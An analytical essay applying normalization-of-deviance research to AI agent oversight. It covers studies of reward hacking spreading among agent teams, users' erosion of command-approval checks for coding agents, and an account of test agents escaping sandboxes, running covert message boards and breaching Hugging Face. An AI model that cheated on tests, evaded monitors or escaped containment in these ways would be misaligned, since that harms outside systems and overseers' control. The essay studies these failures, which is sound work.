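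Backup protections make it harder to see how close a system is to becoming unsafe. When a system has several layers of defence, a breach in one usually has no visible effect because the others still hold. The people responsible for that layer therefore get no warning, and the danger they create depends on what others have done to the remaining layers. Rasmussen concluded that such defences are likely to decay over time wherever pressure to cut costs dominates.

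His main example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. The causes he mapped included extra equipment on board, overloaded trucks, too many passengers, a berth that forced a change in the docking procedure, and time pressure. Different people made these decisions at different times. Each was trying to run one part of the business cheaply, and none was well placed to see the combined effect. Rasmussen thought that if the crew had avoided the mistake that set off such an accident, some other ordinary variation would probably have set it off later.

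In the model, safety campaigns push against the pressure from cost and workload, but they work only while they last, because that pressure never stops. Rasmussen preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. He suggested that operating close to a known limit may be safer than demanding a very wide margin, which people under pressure will wear away in unpredictable ways.

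Rasmussen's theory, unlike Starbuck and Milliken's, doesn't depend on people drawing conclusions from success. A person who has to approve every command an AI agent runs may start approving faster because the job is tedious, without having decided that the agent is safe. The two mechanisms can also combine, as when a manager defends a cheaper practice by pointing out that it has worked so far.

The evidence for Rasmussen's model comes largely from accidents, including Bhopal, Chernobyl and Zeebrugge. This is a weakness because organizations that felt the same pressures but kept their distance from the boundary do not appear in accident reports. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift in various scenarios. The simulation confirms that the forces Rasmussen described would produce the behaviour he predicted, but it cannot establish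 how often real organizations behave that way.

### How people respond to near misses

Experiments can test part of this reasoning on people who have no stake in a real program. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure, or a near miss, in which only chance prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager about as well after a near miss as after a success, in effect giving the manager credit for luck. Their ratings after a failure differed significantly.

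In further experiments by Dillon and Tinsley, participants chose how to operate a vehicle whose wheels might suffer damage. Screenshots published with the paper show that in one experiment both groups saw the same data on failures, but only one group read an additional paragraph about near misses. People who had the near-miss information chose the riskier option more often.

That choice could be rational, because a vehicle that has come through danger before may be sturdier than its makers believed, in which case people should lower their estimate of the risk. Dillon and Tinsley found that this did not fully explain the choice. Participants with near-miss information felt the situation was less dangerous, but they did not necessarily lower the probability they assigned to a failure. If the same happens in a company, a written risk estimate could stay the same while the people reading it become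 less worried.

Whether a near miss reassures people depends on how they interpret it. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that near misses could lead people with varying levels of expertise to take more risk in decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risk when they saw the event as a disaster that did not occur, but were more inclined to take precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Engineers could interpret an O-ring eroded a third of the way through in either way.

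These repeated results are encouraging, but they come from overlapping teams, so they are weaker support than independent replications. Related findings are mixed. Research described in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons* (Dolan, 2019) suggests that outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, is one reason pilots may misread close calls. But *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce an earlier finding that chance outcomes affect how ethical people think a decision was.

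Behaviour outside the laboratory can differ too. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina, and Hurricane Fran threatened the coast soon afterwards. Dillon's *Close encounters* cites a study of evacuation behaviour in the two storms that looked for a "cry wolf" effect and found no evidence of one. The near-miss effect is probably real in some settings, but it is not universal.

### Does gradual change escape notice?

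The best-known experiment on gradual erosion has fared much worse. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), 76 people looked at pictures of a jar holding about $10 in pennies. Each picture came with an estimate of the jar's contents, which in some cases supposedly came from another participant. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, but in one round out of ten, on average, the computer checked the estimate and fined them $5 if it was too far off.

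For half the participants, the estimates stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 at the same point. Both groups then saw the same inflated estimates for six rounds. The people who had seen a gradual increase approved 52% of them, and the others approved 24%. Approving a $14 estimate earned 56 cents but carried an average fine of 50 cents, so participants gained little more than they lost on average.

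In a second experiment with 74 people, the approval rates were 43% and 12%. Gino and Bazerman then paid participants for accurate estimates of their own. Those who had seen the gradual increase guessed an average of $11.14, against $10.23 in the other group. This suggested that the gradual increase had changed what people believed about the jar, though it hadn't moved their estimates all the way to $14.

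In February 2025, Bazerman wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims". He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, and it did not confirm the original results. His statement is on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators record where their data came from. According to the site, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies in the paper, and Bazerman never had the raw data. The failed replication does not show what went wrong in the original, but the paper's percentages are no longer good evidence that people overlook gradual erosion.

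Other research tests whether people slide gradually into misconduct themselves, rather than whether they overlook it in others. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) reports that they can, as they find ways to excuse a series of slightly larger offences. Big Think quotes the researchers behind one such experiment, in which 50% of participants cheated for 25 cents a problem in the first round and 60% cheated for $2.50 in the last. Only about 30% of people who had no chance to cheat in the earlier rounds cheated in the last. But Jacobs's *We Don't Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* describes four experiments in which people were more likely to jump straight into serious corruption than to slide toward it.

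Vaughan's account of NASA holds up fairly well despite this mixed record, because it never depended on people failing to notice the damage. The discredited finding, if true, would have helped explain why a reviewer didn't notice the baseline moving, but NASA's reviewers could have looked up every earlier limit.

### Precedents among AI agents

AI agents can also treat what others have done as a guide to what is acceptable. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The experiments used 20,111 agents, counting each working session of a model as one agent. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would always fail it. Their instructions told them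 not to bypass tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that made the faulty test pass had therefore broken an explicit rule.

Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16. Each team shared a file of everyone's earlier submissions, in which an automatic check had labelled each one accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

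Even in the first round, when the shared file was still empty and the agents had no example to follow, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty file and were not given it. So the jump to 94% reflects both the teammate's example and what the agents knew about how the system graded their work.

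Agents may copy a cheat because the accepted label acts as permission, or because the teammate's code supplies a method that works. The experiments support both explanations. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were told that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which suggests that approval matters. Warnings from honest agents also worked much better when the earlier cheat had no label, with 20% of agents cheating after a warning, compared with 82% when it had been accepted. But when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

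Vaid also tested whether a cheat could spread without any label. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when those networks moved to a second problem, none of the agents cheated. In a separate experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated on a new problem within the same conversation, but this effect largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

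Behavior varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. So not every capable agent copies an accepted violation, and differences in training may explain part of the variation.

The study had no human participants, and its agents had no careers to protect, managers to please or launch schedule to keep. This limits any comparison between the Thiokol engineers and the honest agents whose warnings came too late. The agents' standard also did not move in small steps. A single accepted example was often enough to make rare cheating common, even though every agent's instructions still prohibited it. Vaid used research on human conformity to predict the result, but language models learn from human writing and may reproduce human patterns for that reason alone, so their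 behaviour cannot confirm a theory about why people in organizations conform. The result still matters to a company that runs agents in teams, because one mistaken approval by an automatic check can become a precedent for other agents before any person has looked at it.

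## Have people stopped checking what AI agents do?

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an essay that applied Vaughan's concept to companies that build and use AI. He argued that language models do not follow instructions reliably and that attackers can exploit this by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, file or message that the model reads. Companies still let the model's output trigger actions with real consequences. Because this usually goes well, they lower their guard or drop human review, and they mistake "the absence of a successful attack" for strong security.

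In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called the essay thought-provoking and connected it to his own worry that nobody would care about prompt injection until it did enough economic damage to make headlines. Three weeks later, in a review of the year, he admitted that he ran coding agents with approvals switched off all the time, although he knew the risks well.

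Both arguments leave some doubt about which standard has slipped. Rehberger judges companies by the computer security principle that software should not act on untrusted output, but some companies may never have adopted it. Willison's short definition of deviance includes "ignoring safety protocols", which is the ordinary rule-breaking that Vaughan looked for at NASA and did not find. Coding agents, which write and run software on a user's computer, are a better test because at least one came with an explicit rule that a person should approve its actions.

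### How approval works, and how users relax it

That agent is Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, by default, the agent originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. It could read and search files without asking, because neither changes anything.

Users can relax this check for one type of command at a time by adding an allow-rule, which lets the agent run those commands without asking. A narrow rule might cover a tool that tidies the layout of code, while a broad one might cover any program written in Python. Since a Python program can delete files or send data to a stranger, the broad rule removes most of the protection. Users can also switch off every prompt at once with an option that Anthropic named "dangerously skip permissions" and many programmers call YOLO mode ("you only live once"). Running the agent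 in a sandbox is a safer alternative, but someone has to configure the sandbox for each new thing the agent needs to do.

People check less mainly because the prompts are tiring. After approving many requests, they tend to stop paying attention to them, which is called approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that in 80 of them the action was auto-approved. Without auto-approve, these users would have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions. These reports can't show how often agents do damage, because nobody counted the sessions that went well.

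Most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Someone who reads every request may therefore still not know what they are agreeing to.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference, and they list time pressure among the factors that affect how closely people check. This makes a "don't ask again" button risky, since a single click made out of fatigue can become a lasting rule.

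### More autonomy with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on records of Claude Code sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

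Anthropic interpreted this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company thought the rising interruption rate indicated "some form of active monitoring". The Decoder, a technology news site, gave the increase less weight, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

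Interruptions also differ from approvals in that an approval comes before an action, whereas an interruption may come after the agent has already deleted files. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Stopping a dangerous action was not among the main reasons Anthropic listed, though some of the corrections may have done so. More interruptions therefore show that experienced users are paying attention to the work, but not necessarily to its dangers.

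Another weakness of the comparison between new and experienced users is that it covered only people who had signed up since September 19, 2025. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had therefore averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more relaxed from the start. Anthropic also noted that everyone started with manual approval, so part of the increase may be people finding the setting they had wanted all along.

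Some evidence suggested that the extra trust was deserved. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, a model judged whether the tasks succeeded, and an agent can complete a task without doing it safely.

The longest turns are harder to interpret. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth did not jump when new models came out, so Anthropic concluded that existing models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. But if users gave the agent more freedom without waiting for a better model, habit and growing confidence may have driven part of the increase, as the drift hypothesis would predict.

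### Ninety-seven percent approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported much starker figures. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. Nearly all of those rules were broad: 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that effectively allowed the same. The share of users with such a rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

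The 97% approval rate is a poor warning sign by itself, because a perfectly careful person would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless. Anthropic pointed out that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual commands. That shows people do push back when an agent presents something they can judge, but they may reject a plan merely because they prefer a different approach.

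Anthropic's earlier engineering post gave an approval rate of 93%. If the two figures are comparable, the share of rejected prompts more than halved. Allow-rules should have raised that share, because they remove routine requests and leave the unusual ones. It may have fallen because more capable models proposed fewer bad commands, or because people became less careful.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey from outside the company, provides a little more evidence. Of the 203 developers surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. The share ranged from 36% for access to the internet and connected services to 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, which is still concerning.

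People who closely reviewed an agent's code were only slightly more careful about approving its actions. Among those who closely reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest. This matters because an agent can leak a password or delete a database even when the code it writes is flawless.

Knowing about the dangers did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more actions this way, so Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the difference remained. Willison's own habits fit the pattern. The percentages are rough because the survey relied on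 self-reports and the respondents were not a random sample.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's most direct evidence about whether people read permission prompts came from an experiment. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

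The testers rejected the command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, blocks any of the agent's actions it judges dangerous. The classifier blocked 89% of the commands. Anthropic's totals imply the following breakdown.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
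| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both a person and the classifier to approve every command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have brought back every prompt that auto mode was meant to remove.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Because each tester saw only one dangerous command, these figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start. Still, the decline fits approval fatigue. More surprisingly, testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early on, so fatigue can explain only a small part of the failure. Most of it must have other causes, such as not understanding the command, not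 reading it, or not believing that a paid study would put anything at risk.

That last possibility is a serious limitation. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and people may check a command more carefully when it could erase a month of their work. The testers were also not a random sample of Claude Code's users. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It sells the agent and says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for approval).

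People did much better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants with no professional background in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, such as purchases and emails, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who reviewed each action separately let through 96 of 238 overreaching actions, blocking about 60%. An automated reviewer did no better, blocking about 54%.

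The two studies differ in ways that would favour Yan's participants. They faced 18 prompts instead of dozens, the descriptions were in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so rejections were never rare. An out-of-bounds purchase also differs from a destructive shell command. But the result suggests that people can supervise an agent reasonably well when the requests are few and understandable, so the 13.6% catch rate reflects the kind of prompt as much as human attention.

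Writing rules in advance did not solve the problem in Yan's study. Participants in another group could tell the system to allow, ask about or refuse each category of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved most of the overstepping actions the system asked about. The group blocked only about 40% of overstepping actions, the lowest share of the three groups.

### Automated review becomes the default

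From August 14, 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, though users who had already chosen another setting could keep it. The change later spread to business customers, and by November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan. Sessions launched by programs without a person at the keyboard, and those configured for health data, still started with manual approval.

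Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit code inside the project without review, because programmers can see and undo those edits. The classifier checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and anything that reaches outside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive but mistaken explanation cannot influence its decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

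To support the change, Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an unrequested harmful action serious enough to affect, for example, a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

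This comparison uses real work with real stakes, but it cannot show that auto mode caused the difference. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different jobs. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the harmful share would look smaller there even if auto mode prevented no harm. An AI model did the grading, and the sessions came only from users who had agreed to share their data.

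Outside testers found fewer weaknesses than might be expected, though Anthropic commissioned them. None of Trajectory Labs' 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. This seems mostly due to the models themselves, because the average success rate was only 0.09% even with permission checks bypassed. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier directly with synthetic examples of dangerous behaviour. The classifier initially missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

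The classifier did worse on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions during work at Anthropic, missing 17% of them in tests described in the earlier engineering post. Usually it had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said or approved earlier as consent, for example taking "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. Some of the 52 cases were on record only because an employee had refused the action, so human review evidently worked at least some of the time.

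Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that constantly asking users for confirmation would not keep anyone safe and that auto mode was the better option. But he noted that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent evidence that it could withstand prompt injection. He gave the example of a malicious package whose test instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a second package, which then steals the user's data. Willison had publicly predicted a "challenger disaster" in coding agent security for 2026, though he said he would dearly like to be wrong.

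### Drift, or a better check?

Claude Code's history can be read as a case of drift. At first, a person was supposed to approve each command. Users weakened this rule with allow-rules and bypass mode, largely to save effort, and Anthropic then cited their behaviour as a reason to replace it. The safety baseline also changed. The original rule assumed that users read the prompts, but Anthropic set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". Anthropic's engineers wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves each action.

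The same facts are also consistent with a company noticing that a safeguard had stopped working and replacing it with a better one. A prompt that people approve 97% of the time, and that stops perhaps one dangerous command in seven, offers little protection. Anthropic tested the replacement, auto mode, before making it the default, and published its miss rates. It kept manual approval available and still recommended it for high-stakes changes to live systems. Auto mode also suspends the broad allow-rules that users had written. For people who had been running the agent with no checks, switching to auto mode means more supervision.

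The two accounts differ in whether new evidence of safety came before the change, and the users and the company differ on this point. Most users who wrote a broad allow-rule probably had little evidence beyond the fact that nothing bad had happened yet. That is drift, but because people simply got tired of clicking to approve actions, it resembles Snook's practical drift, or Rasmussen's constant pull toward less effort, more than Vaughan's account of NASA, where groups of engineers analysed the danger and signed a decision to accept it.

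Anthropic's decision was formal and documented, as NASA's were, but it rested on new tests of the replacement. Those tests are good evidence that auto mode is safer than the way most people were using the prompts. They are weaker evidence of how it compares with a careful reviewer, or with prompts that people could understand. Yan's results suggest that the comparison with clearer prompts would have been worth making. If better prompts could have restored a working human check, then the old check was weak partly because it was badly designed, and improving the prompts was an alternative to both tired users and a classifier.

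### What real oversight requires

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, offers a way to judge both the old check and the new one. It draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where researchers were testing how well agents did routine scientific work. The report argues that for oversight to be effective, users need to know what the system can do and how it fails, see enough of what it is doing, have real control over it, and be able to step in before a mistake becomes serious. Without these, oversight is "nominal", meaning that there is a pause button or an approval prompt but nobody can make good use of it.

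By this standard, the approval prompt was weak from the start. Users could intervene but often didn't know enough to decide whether they should, because they saw a command without its likely effects. Passi and Singh think this imbalance is common, partly because a confirmation prompt is much easier to build than a clear account of what an agent has done.

One of their cases shows that an agent's work can go wrong even when every action is harmless. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them. By chance that fly was typical, so the final numbers fell within the accepted range and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing how the agent had done the work.

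A classifier that looks for destructive commands would have had no reason to block anything in that run. Auto mode may be better than a tired person at stopping an agent from deleting a database, but it does not check whether the agent did the job properly, and the prompts it removes at least gave users a chance to look. Passi and Singh add that reliable agents can be harder to supervise than unreliable ones, because people become complacent when failures are rare.

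The evidence from one laboratory is narrow, and its researchers examined the agents' work after each run instead of supervising them live. But Passi and Singh's main recommendation applies widely. They want the companies that build agents and the organizations that deploy them to share a burden that now falls mostly on individual users. Otherwise users become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Auto mode moves some of the checking to the builder, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for the dangerous commands that get through.

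If experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them, they need a record of what the agent did. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary, but only 20% said they logged or audited its actions.

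## What did OpenAI staff see before agents breached Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had noticed related behaviour about six weeks before the breach and again two weeks before. OpenAI did not stop the work after either observation.

OpenAI published a technical report on August 26 with a dated record of the alerts and some of the decisions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, conducted the investigation. OpenAI supplied nearly all the evidence behind both reports.

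The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model the public could already use.

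### From the first sighting to the restart

During training in May, agents began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that OpenAI had provided only for installing software. The notes grew into an improvised message board. By May 26, some agents had also reached the internet without permission. Around then, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed some of this internet access. OpenAI did not name the team in its report or describe any action that followed.

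On June 27 a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the software service as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Agents had taken administrator control of the service the day before, but responders didn't find evidence of that until July 5.

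The agents had already sent the service so much traffic that it crashed late on July 4. Responders took it offline and revoked the agents' access. Over the next day they put a rebuilt version online, removed a login that many agents had shared, and closed the security hole. They also reported the flaw to the software's developer. But OpenAI acknowledged that the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered.

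OpenAI approved a restart on July 7, according to METR, and researchers launched several large ExploitGym experiments with at least tens of thousands of agents. The repairs failed, and agents reached the internet again in the first minutes of July 8. By that afternoon they had a new message board. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from July 11 to July 13.

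### Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer checking whether the breach had affected its data. On July 19 an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual account activity, and about five and a half hours later responders began shutting down the ExploitGym runs. Agents had triggered the alert by breaking into OpenAI's own systems, in a separate intrusion from the attack on Hugging Face. Staff connected the two companies' investigations on July 20, a week after the breach had ended, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents were involved.

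OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It estimates that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be right, although the company developed the system knowing what the agents had done. Such an alert might not have changed the outcome. A security tool had already raised an alert two weeks before the breach, and the run continued on the advice of the on-call staff, even though responders understood much of what they saw.

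### What the July responders did not know

Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy fits these events well. The secrecy was more complete at OpenAI than at NASA, where only the seriousness of the O-ring damage was lost as reports moved up to management. Eight days after OpenAI's responders identified the message board on June 27, the leaders of the response still did not know it existed. They had not heard about it from those responders or from the team that saw the board in May.

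OpenAI blames this partly on how it divided up the work. Misbehaviour by agents did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident, and understanding it took specialists from several teams. A security engineer would ask how an agent got in, while an alignment researcher, who studies whether models pursue the goals their developers intended, would also ask why it tried and whether it would try again.

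Staff addressed the security engineer's question with the July repairs. They recognized a serious compromise, found the hole and closed it within two days, a far better response than NASA's to the problems with its booster joints. But they treated the problem mainly as a weakness in the infrastructure. After the repair, the same kinds of agents took the same test and found another way out. NASA made a similar mistake after the 1983 foam strike, when it repaired the tiles but not the foam.

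The rebuild also erased the messages on the old board. This temporarily removed a danger, but the live service no longer held the clearest sign that agents were working together.

OpenAI also had other warnings that nobody had put together. When it later searched its training records, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had both increased during the training runs behind the research model. Some of the probing had earned the model a reward, which made it more likely to probe again. Agents communicated without permission at a fairly steady rate, but the more serious cases, such as passing each other data, rose sharply. There is no sign that anyone had noticed the trend and failed to pass it on, so this was not structural secrecy. OpenAI had mostly monitored agents doing coding work inside the company, and had monitored training and tests much less.

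The test had a flaw that made cheating more likely. ExploitGym's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents read the creators' paper during the July runs while looking for ways to cheat, so it was public by then.

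### Did anyone accept the risk?

Vaughan's explanation applies only if someone examines the danger and officially accepts it, so lost information alone is not enough. Of the decisions at OpenAI, the one on June 27 comes closest. Staff investigated a danger signal, and the activity continued. That resembles one round of the cycle Vaughan found in the shuttle program, although advice from on-call staff is much less formal than a signed review.

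The reasons behind that advice are not public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the company's report contains essentially no reasoning by its employees, an omission that matters most here. The responders may have thought the test was working as intended, since ExploitGym asks agents to hack things. They may also have been used to models cheating. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a long-standing problem found in all the leading language models, and says it has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed. If the responders saw the message board as one more case of a familiar problem, it was what Vaughan calls a routine signal, and her account would fit their decision closely. But without their notes or testimony, this is a guess.

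The July 7 restart was a more formal decision, since someone had to approve it. METR attributes the approval only to "OpenAI". If the approvers relied on the leaders of the incident response, who did not know about the board, they were not accepting the risk posed by cooperating agents. The evidence for structural secrecy therefore weakens the case for normalization, because people can't get used to a danger they don't know about.

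Executives also appear to have received a broader warning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, describes emails in which two employees warned top executives, months before the breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no further security measures.

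By this account, executives answered the employees, although the headline says OpenAI ignored them. The executives gave the schedule as their reason, which is the clearest sign of production pressure in the case. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) compares the case to the Ford Pinto, which would make it amoral calculation. The comparison would hold if the executives believed the tests were dangerous and went ahead anyway. Their reported reply shows that they put the schedule first, but not how dangerous they thought the tests were. They may have trusted the sandboxes to contain whatever the monitoring missed.

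### Normalization in six weeks?

The breach began 46 days after May 26, whereas more than four years passed between NASA's first eroded O-ring and the loss of *Challenger*. Normalization can still happen in a short period, because standards shift through decisions, and an AI company can make as many decisions about its tests in a month as NASA made about shuttle launches in a year. The stronger objection to calling this normalization is that the later decisions do not seem to have built on the earlier ones. NASA's reviewers cited past flights to justify the next one, but there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI cited the June 27 decision to justify the restart, and the leaders of the July response could hardly have done so.

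Journalists have mostly described the case as one of missed warnings. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, wrote that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, traced the missed chances back to late May. This description fits most of the sequence better than normalization of deviance does. It fits June 27 less well, because responders found the message board that day and the on-call staff judged that the run could continue.

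Each of these decisions may have been easier because OpenAI was already used to weak safeguards. The two employees' emails suggest that weak monitoring of tests was a known problem months earlier. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people who said that some staff had raised concerns about security before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. That would have been enough time for such a habit to form. But the article is about security practices in general, starting with a recording device that OpenAI found in an executive conference room. It is not evidence that anyone had accepted the risk of agents escaping from tests.

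METR's investigation could not settle the question. OpenAI limited it to the period from June 26 to July 13, which left out the May observation. The agreed terms also excluded how well the safeguards had worked and how well OpenAI had investigated the incident. The investigators spent six days at the company and saw only one agent's transcript from before the July rebuild. Several OpenAI researchers told them that the models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May, but METR does not say when the researchers learned this. If they knew at the time, the information was much more widely available inside OpenAI than the company's report suggests. Their account would reveal little about what staff overlooked if they worked it out after the breach.

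### Safeguards that the tests did not use

OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards". The safeguards were reduced compared with those on OpenAI's released products, which have classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests and instructions that tell the model to stay within its task. OpenAI also offers customers an automatic reviewer similar to Claude Code's auto mode. The ExploitGym agents ran without the classifiers, the instructions or the reviewer.

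The setup probably made a large difference. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI gave models the instructions and software from Codex, its coding product. This could reduce their tendency to break into infrastructure outside the task to less than 1% of its level in the original setup. The automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. These are the company's own results, from tests it designed after it knew what to look for.

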